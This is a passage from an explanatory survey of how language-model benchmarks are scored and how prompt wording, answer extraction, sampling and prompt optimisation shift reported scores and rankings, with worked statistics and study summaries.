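A benchmark can present a multiple-choice question to a model in two forms. For example, a question might ask whether Earth's core consists mainly of basalt, iron, magma or quartz. In the letter form, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the right answer is "B". In the completion form, the prompt contains only the question, and the software puts each option in turn after "Answer:" and compares the probabilities the model gives them.

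The completion form suits small base models, which often cannot answer questions with lettered options. Stronger models can do much better with letters. For example, Mistral-7B scored 60.0% on ARC-Challenge with completions on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 78.6% with letters in the test by Gu and colleagues. The completion form also cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above", because the model doesn't see the other options.

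Completions have a further difficulty, which is that long answers tend to have low probabilities because they contain more tokens. Suppose the question is which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, and the model gives "oxygen" a log-probability of −3.0 and "carbon dioxide" −4.2. Oxygen wins. If the tester divides each figure by the number of characters in the answer, 6 and 14, the results are −0.50 and −0.30, and carbon dioxide wins. Another correction asks how much the question itself raises the answer's probability:

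score(a) = ln [ P(a | question) / P(a | "Answer:") ]

Gu and colleagues compared these corrections on 15 base models and fixed one for each test. They use the character count for MMLU and the formula above for ARC-Challenge. Scores with the fixed correction were, on average, at most about a point lower than with the best correction for each model.

Under the standard, testers run every model with both letters and completions and keep the higher score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the open model family OLMo 2, uses this method. In the notation used earlier, this replaces S(M, P₀) with the larger of two scores, so a small model and a large one can each use the form that suits it.

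### Getting the answer out of the reply

Kojima and colleagues used two prompts to get an answer that software could read. The first elicited the model's reasoning. The second repeated the first prompt and that reasoning, then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the software took the first number that followed. If the model wrote "probably 375 and 376", the recorded answer was 375.

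The wording of the second prompt could determine the result. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that need several facts.

| Answer prompt | Without reasoning | With "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the answer format | 12.7% | 54.8% |
| "The answer is" | 54.3% | 52.3% |

Reasoning seems to add 42 points with the tailored prompt but subtract 2 with the other. Guessing would score about 50%, so the 12.7% score almost certainly means that the software could not read most of the answers. A designer who sees a score far below chance should look at the replies before drawing conclusions about the model.

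In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that common software for scoring GSM8K took the last number in a reply as the answer, although zero-shot prompts often led models to put the answer in a marked box. Few-shot prompts seemed to help because their examples led models to write answers where the software read them. Once Cheng and colleagues made the software read the box, zero-shot prompts beat all the few-shot prompts they had tried.

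Replacing the questions and solutions in the examples with "xxx", and keeping only the closing phrase "So the answer is", still raised scores under the uncorrected scoring. Recent models such as Qwen2.5 therefore mainly learned the output format from the examples. Older models such as Llama-2-7B still gained from examples after the correction, so the reasoning itself helped them.

Asking for reasoning can also hurt a model's performance when a benchmark requires a strict output format. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning and required answers in JSON, a structured data format. When the prompt asked for reasoning, 11 of 13 models produced valid JSON less often, and Mistral-7B's rate fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. The reasoning used up tokens that the models needed for the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced valid JSON slightly more often, and its score on one level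 of the test rose from 10.2% to 42.7%.

More tolerant grading software avoids some of these errors. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, reports that even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer. Its grader accepts the option's letter, its exact text, or both. The grader ignores capitalisation and punctuation, and is designed to detect negation so that a reply rejecting an option does not count as choosing it.

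### Temperature and number of attempts

Temperature sets how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which makes results nearly repeatable. Higher settings give different replies to the same prompt. Testers cannot always choose the temperature. OpenAI fixed it at 1 for o1-preview, its first reasoning model. When output is random, a single run gives only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy, and the designer has to decide how to count several attempts.

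Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With k attempts, the common measures are

average accuracy = p

at least one right = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

all right = pᵏ

For p = 0.4 and k = 5, these come to 40%, 92% and 1%. Results tables often call the second measure "pass@k", so "pass@1" is ordinary accuracy on one attempt. The result of a majority vote also depends on how the wrong attempts are distributed. If they are spread over three options at 20% each, the right answer will usually win a large vote. If they all fall on one option, the vote will usually be wrong, and more attempts make that more likely.

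Voting was part of a well-known dispute in December 2023, when Google introduced its Gemini models. The main text of Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04% on MMLU with a previous best of 86.4%, which GPT-4 had scored with five examples and no written-out reasoning. Gemini Ultra had produced 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agreed on an answer, the harness used it. Otherwise, it used the model's most likely answer without a chain of thought. Google chose the agreement threshold using MMLU's validation questions, which are separate from the test questions.

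Google's results table also gave both models under both protocols.

| Protocol | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| 32 chains of thought | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra by 2.75 points |
| Mixed, as in the main text | 90.04% | 86.4% | Gemini Ultra by 3.64 points |

Which model scores higher depends on the protocol, and the two margins are almost the same size. Google also reported that Gemini Ultra was the first model to exceed human experts on MMLU, whose accuracy the benchmark's creators estimated at 89.8%. With five examples, the model scored about six points below that estimate.

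Either protocol is defensible by itself. Five examples were the customary test, and 32 chains of thought came closer to the best each model could do. Comparing one model's score under the first protocol with another's under the second is harder to defend, because one model gets much more computation per question. Even testing both models with 32 chains of thought may have favored Gemini Ultra. The voting method raised its score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by only 0.9, and Google had worked out the method while developing Gemini. Google might have found a different method if it had been trying to raise GPT-4's score.

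### Standards for fixing the choices

Shared software is the simplest way to stop everyone from making their own choices. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes EleutherAI's open-source harness, which stores prompt formats and scoring methods for many benchmarks as code. People who use the same task and settings therefore run the same test. Gu and colleagues argue that someone must also explain the settings, because developers who don't know the reasons for a choice tend to make their own.

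OLMES documents a reason for each decision, including the decision to put a space before each option's letter. Many models represent a letter after a space and a letter at the start of a line as different tokens, so the space makes the "B" in the list of options the same token as the "B" in the answer. OLMES covers ten multiple-choice tests for base models. Medmarks has looser rules because it covers instruction-tuned and reasoning models and includes open-ended tasks.

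| Choice | OLMES | Medmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One fixed format per test, with five hand-picked examples | The benchmark's original prompt; failing that, one from HELM or EleutherAI's harness; failing that, a new one |
| Form of answer | Letters and completions, keeping the higher score | Written reply, with a tolerant grader for multiple choice |
| Randomness | None, since it compares probabilities | The settings each model's developer recommends |
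| Repetition | One pass, on 1,000 sampled questions for most large tests | Three runs of most multiple-choice tests, two with shuffled options |

The Medmarks rule for prompts keeps new results comparable with old ones, and it stops the suite's designers from writing prompts that happen to suit a favourite model. It also carries over any weakness in the original prompt. To reduce that risk, Warner and colleagues add format instructions and an instruction to think step by step when an existing prompt doesn't specify how to answer.

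Shuffling the answer options checks whether a model prefers certain positions. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) found that Gemini Pro, a smaller relative of Gemini Ultra, chose D far too often on MMLU. Strong models still have this problem to some extent. Warner and colleagues tested models on M-ARC, a small medical test, with the options shuffled and with their order fixed. Over three runs, Grok 4's best and worst scores were 11 points apart with shuffling and 2 points apart without it. For GPT-5.1, the gap was 5 points with shuffling and 3 without. Most of Grok 4's variation therefore came from the order of the options, which a single run in the original order would not have revealed.

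### What still helps a reasoning model

Many of these rules date from models that produced step-by-step reasoning only when prompts included examples of it. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reported that few-shot prompts "consistently" worsened its reasoning model's performance. It advised users to describe the problem, specify the output format and leave out examples.

The examples in older benchmarks might have been worse than the model's own reasoning. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Harm to Help*, using long solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written to problems similar to each test question. They tested five reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, three examples lowered accuracy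 by 4 to 8 points.

The models sometimes copied steps from an example because its wording resembled the question, and sometimes failed to adapt its method. One problem asked for seatings in which nobody had a neighbour on both sides. The example forbade certain adjacent pairs, and the model then forbade any two people from sitting together, a much stricter condition. When Wang and colleagues removed the example before the model gave its final answer, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed lower than with a prompt that had no example.

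DeepSeek's "consistently" is still too strong. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the same model's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels rose from 76.77% with no examples to 91.29% with 30. The examples probably helped because they show where reviewers draw the line between two stars and three, which the model can't work out by reasoning. As in the 2022 debate about examples, the test seems to be whether they contain information the model lacks, and a mathematics problem is usually complete without them.

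Microsoft researchers built Medprompt to get the most out of GPT-4. For each question, it finds similar solved questions and adds explanations that GPT-4 wrote, leaving out any that reached the wrong answer. GPT-4 then answers the question several times with the options shuffled, and Medprompt takes a majority vote. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) compares this method with o1-preview on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 Turbo scored 81.4% with five ordinary examples and 90.2% with Medprompt, while o1-preview scored 96.0% with a plain zero-shot prompt.

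Nori and colleagues then tried the parts of Medprompt on o1-preview. Five examples lowered its MedQA score, and a more detailed description of the task helped only slightly. Telling the model to reason for longer raised scores on every benchmark they tried, and so did voting. So the parts of Medprompt that still worked were those that used more computation. GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt still outscored o1-preview on at least one benchmark, MMLU's clinical knowledge questions, by 95.8% to 93.6%.

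At 2024 prices, GPT-4o with a few examples reached about 88% on MedQA for $5 of computation, GPT-4o with Medprompt reached 92% for $50, and a vote over five o1-preview runs reached 96% for $500. Each four-point gain means about 51 more right answers, which cost roughly 90 cents apiece in the first step and nearly $9 in the second.

Telling a reasoning model to "think step by step" now seems to achieve very little. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions 25 times with that phrase and 25 times with an instruction to answer directly. The phrase improved the average accuracy of o3-mini by 2.9% and o4-mini by 3.1%, but lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 3.3%. Replies took 20% to 80% longer with the phrase.

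Models without built-in reasoning gained more from the step-by-step prompt, with improvements ranging from 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the comparison prompt included an instruction to answer "without any explanation or thinking". When Meincke and colleagues removed that instruction, many of these models reasoned anyway, so part of the gain came from no longer forbidding them to reason. The step-by-step prompt also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%. This measure is demanding, since a model with a 90% chance of being right on each attempt would get all 25 right only 7% of the time, but it matters to anyone who needs consistent answers.

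Results tables only partly report the effort level, output limit and number of attempts behind a reasoning model's score. The table in *DeepSeek-R1* shows that DROP, a reading test, was run with three examples, despite the company's advice, and marks AIME as "Pass@1". For MMLU it gives only the scoring method, exact match. Warner and colleagues print the effort level beside some model names, such as "GPT-5.1 (med)". They ran the leading commercial models at their default settings, which meant medium effort for GPT-5.1, high for Gemini 3 Pro and no extended reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They therefore ranked the products as sold, and the ranking might change if every model ran at its highest setting. When they raised the effort of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models from medium to high, scores improved on nearly every dataset. The output limit can also matter. MiroThinker 1.5 30B reached the 32,000-token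 cap on 13% of its replies.

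## How far can wording alone move a score, and how can a benchmark report that?

Two prompt templates can produce different scores even when they call for the same answer, include the same examples and allow the same room for reasoning. One may have a colon after "Question" and the other a dash, or one may use "select" and the other "choose". A benchmark designer who reports a single score needs to know how large these differences can get and whether they can change which model ranks first.

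### Formatting and paraphrases in models of 2023 and 2024

The best-known measurement comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts, such as separators, spaces and capital letters. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 points between formats. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect. As with the order of examples, how well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another.

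That figure is the largest difference across many tasks, so it is a poor guide to a typical one. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions instead. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks from three benchmarks. One simple task is to decide whether all the words in a list belong to a given category. For 25 of the 39 tasks, they used between 136 and 259 versions of the instruction. Different versions usually produced model rankings that agreed only weakly or moderately.

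On a large benchmark, much of this variation averages out. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates that differed in punctuation and spacing. Within a single subject, such as law, a model's best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart. Across all 57 subjects combined, the differences were much smaller, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. For most models, the best templates differed from subject to subject. Punctuation and spacing therefore have fairly little effect on MMLU's overall score, but they could account for a five-point gap between two models in law.

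### Measurements on newer models

Instruction-tuned models have since had far more training on varied requests. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open ones on six multiple-choice tests. It altered the prompts in four ways that left the right answer unchanged: errors such as typos and split words, padding such as quotation marks or blank lines, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The table shows how many points each model lost from the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six tests.

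| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases hardly affected any model except GPT-5, while typos affected all of them. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its accuracy might drop less at its usual settings. Romanou and colleagues note that a language model's paraphrases may be easier to understand than what people write, because they use more standard language. Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate when it could reason before answering, but the worst kinds of typing error still lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without reasoning.

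Applying just one of these changes also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This count includes cases in which only two neighbours swapped places, so the rank correlation is more informative, with 1 meaning that two rankings are identical and about 0 that they are unrelated. Without examples in the prompt, the correlation was 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt had quotation marks or blank lines around it, and 0.87 to 0.91 when it had split words or extra spaces around punctuation.

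Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found much steadier rankings. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 questions from six tests, then tested 34 models on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions, five scored about the same and one scored higher. Yet the order of the models barely changed, with Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement with a maximum of 1, above 0.9 on every test.

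The choice of models probably explains much of the disagreement. The models in the study by Lunardi and colleagues ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, and a loss of a few points cannot reorder models spread that widely. The models in *Brittlebench* started only about 2 to 10 points apart. People pay most attention to the top of a leaderboard, where scores are close, so *Brittlebench*, which found less stable rankings, is the better guide there.

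Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models had memorised the original wording of some questions. More models did tend to lose accuracy on older tests, but with only six tests the trend was not statistically significant.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent figures in *The Wording Effect*. They gave eight open models 500 problems from each of three tests, with an average of 20 rewordings per problem, and let the models reason before answering. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. Across all models and tests, the gap between the share solved in at least one wording and the share solved in every wording averaged 74.7 points.

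These extremes take the best or worst wording separately for each problem, so no single set of prompts would produce either of them. The gap between them grows with the number of rewordings. If a model had an independent 95% chance of solving a problem in each of 20 wordings, it would solve it in all 20 only 36% of the time. Phi-4's 38.2% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its accuracy on a typical rewording was much below 93%.

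The result also depends on every rewording keeping the same answer. In one example, a problem about the thickness of four books became a string of questions, and Phi-4 replied that it lacked enough information. That would be the right reply if the rewording had left out a number. A language model checked for such errors, but Thakur and colleagues did not compare its judgments with people's. For an average of 45.9% of problems, the models solved the original wording but failed at least one rewording. When different language models did the rewriting, checking and grading, that share fell as low as 34.0%.

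Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, since strong models lost many more problems than they gained when prompts were reworded. Much of that imbalance follows from the models' high starting scores, because a model that already solves 95% of the problems can gain at most 5 percentage points from rewording but can lose up to 95.

### How much of the variation comes from the scoring?

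The previous section described graders that marked correct replies wrong because of their form. If a new template leads a model to write "the second option" instead of "B", a strict grader records lower accuracy even though only the form of the answer has changed. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such grading errors account for much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording.

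One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional scoring method compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer options. The alternative let the model write a reply, then used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether the reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates with the conventional method. The standard deviation was 28 points with that method and 0.5 points with the language-model judge.

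Rankings became steadier too. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates for the same four open models.

| Test | Option probabilities | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A correlation of 0.50 still leaves considerable disagreement about how the models rank on GPQA Diamond. With only four models, swapping two of them can change the correlation a lot, and it rose to 0.90 when Hua and colleagues added three commercial models. The judge also grades a written reply, which the older method never asks for, so some of the improvement may come from letting models answer in their usual way rather than from the change in grading.

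A rule-based grader can be as stable as a judge if it recognises equivalent answers. On MATH, the conventional grader simplified expressions and checked whether they were equal, and its rank correlation was 0.96, the same as the judge's.

People also graded Gemma-2's replies to a sample of 50 questions per test under all 12 templates. The model was either right with every template or wrong with every template on 73% of the questions, and on 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. So even with human graders, the template changed whether Gemma-2 was right on nearly half of the GPQA Diamond questions. The average score can still stay steady because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

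The two sides' findings are largely compatible. Hua and colleagues show that a strict grader can create huge swings in a benchmark's average, and that the average is fairly stable once the grader accepts equivalent replies. They varied only the template around the question. Thakur and colleagues changed the question itself and used a language-model judge, so strict grading cannot explain most of the changes they found. Their measure shows how often some rewording changes the result on a question, which matters to someone who asks it once, but it does not show how far an average score would move.

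Strict grading may have affected the results of Lunardi and colleagues, who read each model's answer from a single token. Six of their models, including Google's gemma-7b-it, had almost the same scores as one another on all six tests, each close to the 25% expected from guessing. Unrelated models are very unlikely to match so closely unless the software read the same option number from nearly every reply.

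The wording of the judge's prompt matters too. Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of the judging instructions for AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares open-ended replies. The ranking of four models of similar ability changed in 36% of the versions. Judges are probably steadier on factual tests, because checking a reply against a known answer leaves less to opinion than choosing the better of two essays. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies which features of a judge's prompt, such as calling the judge "an expert evaluator", are associated with better agreement between different judge models. Designers who use a judge should publish its prompt and try at least a few variants.

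Another test avoids much of the grading problem by scoring what a model does in a game. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutumnBench, a set of small grid worlds whose rules a player has to discover by acting in them. The researchers tried four prompts on three models, using 24 problems scored from 0 to 1.

| Prompt | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
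|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| More explicit instructions | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Revised with a prompt-improving tool | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| With the tutorial for human players | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Each model did best with a different prompt, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first place to last when the revised prompt replaced the original. Warrier and colleagues call the differences modest, typically under 0.1, though Claude's best and worst scores are 0.20 apart. With 24 problems and one attempt at each, the standard error on a score is roughly 0.04 to 0.09, so the experiment is too small to show either that the prompts matter little or that each model needs its own prompt. It does show that the prompts they tried cannot explain the gap between models and people. On the full benchmark, o3 scored 27.5% and the human baseline was 90.2%.

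### Which summary suits which purpose?

A designer who runs many templates gets a list of scores and can condense it in several ways. Suppose two models each take a test with ten templates. Model A scores 71, 72, 72, 73, 73, 74, 74, 75, 75 and 76. Model B scores 52, 66, 74, 75, 76, 77, 78, 79, 80 and 81.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 73.5 | 73.8 | Comparing models when nobody knows which prompt people will use |
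| Median | 73.5 | 76.5 | Describing performance with a typical prompt |
| Lowest score | 71 | 52 | Products in which a bad result is costly and users write their own prompts |
| Highest score | 76 | 81 | Choosing a model for an application whose developer will choose the prompt |
| Spread (highest minus lowest) | 5 | 29 | Warning readers how much the prompt matters |

The mean scores are nearly equal, but a developer who controls the prompt should prefer B, while a company whose customers write their own prompts may prefer A. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend using the mean to measure robustness and each model's best prompt to build an application.

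The lowest and highest scores depend heavily on how many templates the designer tries, because adding a template can widen the gap between them but never narrow it. Quantiles depend less on the number of templates. Q(p) is the score that a fraction p of the templates do not exceed, apart from ties. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the 95% quantile as the level an expert prompt writer could reach, and the 5% quantile for consumer products whose users lack that skill.

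A designer should say whether "worst case" means the worst template or the worst wording of each question. If a model gets half the questions right with one template and the other half right with a second template, its worst template scores 50%. Counting only the questions it gets right with both templates gives 0%. The stricter count suits an application that must handle any phrasing of the same request. That count means little without the number of wordings tested, so a benchmark should report both.

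Romanou and colleagues use another summary, the share of variation that comes from the prompt. They split the variance of right and wrong answers into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance within questions

A model that scores 80% has a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. All of that variance is between questions if the model gets the same 80% of questions right under every wording, and within questions if it has an 80% chance on every question each time the wording changes. The within-question share was about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so this share also includes any randomness in the replies. A high share doesn't mean that the average score moves much, since changes on individual questions can cancel out.

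A benchmark that compares models should report at least whether rewording the prompt changes their ranking and how far it moves their scores, because either one alone could mislead readers. *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to describe life on another planet, tries five alternative wordings of its prompt and reports the rank correlation between wordings and the average size of the change in a model's score. If a new wording added five points to every model's score, the rank correlation would be 1 and the average change would be five points.

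Designers who want to show that wording does not matter need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than some margin. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because there may just have been too few questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) applies an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points to three set-ups for a law school admission test, including a detailed prompt with an expert persona and an instruction to reply with only a letter.

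### Estimating a hundred templates for the price of two

MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so running 100 templates on every question requires about 1.4 million replies from each model. PromptEval, a method from Maia Polo and colleagues, estimates the templates' scores from a small fraction of those replies.

The results form a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question. A cell contains 1 if the model answers that question correctly with that template, and 0 otherwise. A template's score is the average of its row.

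The software first chooses which template-question pairs to test. It picks one of the least-used templates, then one of the least-used questions not yet paired with that template. It repeats this until the budget runs out, which spreads the sample evenly across templates and questions. The tester then runs the model on the chosen pairs and grades the replies.

Next, the software fits a statistical model to the results. In its simplest form, this has one number for each template and one for each question:

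P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is how well template i works for the language model under test, and βⱼ is how hard question j is. If the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance is 73% if θᵢ is larger by 1, and 88% if it is larger by 2. This is the Rasch model from educational testing, with templates in place of pupils. Fitting it takes a few seconds on a laptop.

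The fitted model then supplies a probability for every empty cell, and the estimated score of a template combines real results with predictions:

estimated score = (correct answers in filled cells + predicted probabilities in empty cells) / number of questions

Suppose a template has run on four of ten questions and got three right, and the predicted probabilities of a correct answer on the other six add up to 3.9. Its estimated score is 6.9 out of 10, or 69%, compared with 75% on the four questions alone. The lower estimate makes sense if those four were easier than the rest. Sorting the estimates for all templates gives the median and other quantiles of the score across templates.

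Simple averages do badly with such small samples. If a tester spreads 200 replies over 100 templates, each template gets two questions, and its average can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The Rasch model corrects for question difficulty but still has little data on each template. Better versions of PromptEval therefore describe a template by its features, such as line breaks and dashes, or by 25 numbers that represent its text, so that results for one template help estimate similar ones.

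Maia Polo and colleagues checked the method against fully evaluated grids. On MMLU, they report accurate quantiles over 100 templates using 2% of the grid, as many evaluations as running two templates in the ordinary way. The median often needed less than 1%, while the extremes needed more. In their experiment with judges' prompts, also using about 2% of the grid, the version that represents each template's text was off by 1.2 to 1.4 points on average, compared with 6.5 to 7.7 for simple averages.

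The formula assumes that a template which helps on one question helps on all of them. That could be false on a mixed test, where an instruction to show calculations might help with physics questions but hurt performance on history questions. Maia Polo and colleagues fit each subject separately, which reduces the problem. They also acknowledge that someone still has to choose the templates. If a hundred templates differ only in punctuation, the results measure the effect of punctuation precisely but don't show how the model responds to a vague request. With 20 templates instead of 100, PromptEval was still better than simple averages, but by less.

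### What mixed models add

NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, summarises a longer document, AI 800-3, which recommends that evaluators state which accuracy they are estimating. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, while generalised accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions from which the test is sampled. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty to the estimate of generalised accuracy.

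AI 800-3 estimates generalised accuracy with generalised linear mixed models. A simple one looks like this:

ln [ P(correct) / (1 − P(correct)) ] = αₘ + uⱼ

The left side is the log-odds, which turns a probability into a number that can take any value. αₘ is the ability of language model m, and uⱼ is how easy question j is. "Mixed" means that the method estimates a separate ability for each language model but treats the questions as random draws from a population. The formula has the same structure as PromptEval's, except that a language model's ability replaces the quality of a template and the question term has the opposite sign.

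NIST applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. It gave scores similar to ordinary averages, with narrower margins of error, but it required more assumptions about the data. Unlike an average, it also showed that the chemistry questions on GPQA Diamond were especially hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions the models would miss. On two reasoning tasks, the models averaged about 83%, but they answered each table-reading question more consistently than each logical-fallacy question.

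The summary covers variation between questions and between repeated attempts, and leaves out the prompt. A designer with results from several templates could add it:

log-odds = αₘ + uⱼ + vᵢ + wₘᵢ

vᵢ is the effect of template i on all models, and wₘᵢ is how much that template suits model m in particular. If the v terms are large and the w terms small, changing the template raises or lowers everyone together and the ranking is safe. If the w terms are large, the ranking depends on the template. The weak agreement between models that Sclar and colleagues found suggests that designers should not leave w out.

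### Why the best of ten prompts looks too good

After trying several prompts, a tester may want to report the highest score. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and the test has 500 questions. The standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2 points

The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the expected best score is 70 + 1.54 × 2.05, or about 73.2%. The winning prompt is no better than the other nine, and its extra three points would disappear on new questions. With 100 equally good prompts, the multiplier is about 2.5, and the best score is about five points too high.

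In practice, the prompts usually run on the same questions. An easy set then raises all ten scores together, which does not help any one prompt to win. If ρ is the correlation between two prompts' results on the same question, the excess becomes

excess ≈ 1.54 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

For equally good prompts, 1 − ρ is the within-question share of the variance, which Romanou and colleagues measured. The excess is about 2.2 points if that share is one half and about 1.6 if it is a quarter. These figures are rough because the altered prompts in their study were not all equally good, but an advantage of that size can decide a close comparison. A developer who tries ten prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's gets this advantage even if its model is no better.

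Chance also inflates the spread between the best and worst prompts. With a share of one half, ten equally good prompts on 500 questions would differ by about 4.5 points from best to worst. Many of the tasks in Mizrahi and colleagues' study had only 100 questions and well over 100 prompts. Under the same assumptions, 150 equally good prompts would show a spread of about 17 points on such a task. The 76-point spread that Sclar and colleagues found is far too large to come from chance alone, but a ten-point spread on a small task may be entirely due to chance.

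Choosing the prompt on separate data removes the bias. If the tester picks the winner on 250 of the questions and reports its score on the other 250, the expected score is 70% again. The standard error rises to 2.9 points because the score is based on fewer questions, so it is better to find separate development questions and keep all 500 for the held-out test set. The bias can return if the tester changes the prompt after seeing the test score. Avoiding this matters even more with automatic prompt optimisers, which can try hundreds of candidates in a single run.

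## What does a prompt optimised for each model change, and what does it cost?

Prompt optimisation is an automatic search for the instructions or examples that score best on a small set of questions with known answers. It lets a benchmark designer give each model its own prompt without writing every prompt by hand. The software only has to send text to the model and grade the replies, so it also works on models whose developers have not released the weights.

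In the notation used earlier, the search picks the template P* with the highest score on one set of questions, and the benchmark reports its score on another:

P* = the candidate P that maximises S_validation(M, P)

reported score = S_test(M, P*)

Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe a simple version of prompt optimisation that splits the labelled questions into training, validation and test sets. Their software runs a starting prompt on the training questions and collects the wrong answers. It gives the prompt and these errors to a language model, which writes revised prompts. The software then uses the validation questions to choose which revision to keep. After up to three rounds, it runs the chosen prompt on 200 test questions not used in the search.

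Early methods differ mostly in what the prompt-writing model is given. In APE (2022), a language model generates candidate instructions and the software scores them. OPRO (2023) also gives the model earlier instructions with their scores, so it can improve on them. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) lists two more: ProTeGi, which revises a prompt using written criticism of its failures, and PromptBreeder, which improves both the prompts and its instructions for changing them.

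### Searching for examples and instructions

One of the optimisers in DSPy, a Stanford framework for building programs out of language-model calls, is bootstrap few-shot with random search, which looks for good examples and leaves the instructions unchanged. It runs the starting prompt on training questions and keeps each reply that reaches the right answer, together with its reasoning. It then draws random sets of these replies, adds each set to the prompt as solved examples, and scores the resulting prompts on the validation questions. Nobody has to write out the reasoning by hand, but a reply that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning can end up in the prompt.

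*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) introduced MIPRO, which searches over instructions and examples together. DSPy includes a second version, MIPROv2, which first collects sets of examples in the way just described. A language model called the proposer then writes candidate instructions from a summary of the data, a description of the program and some solved examples.

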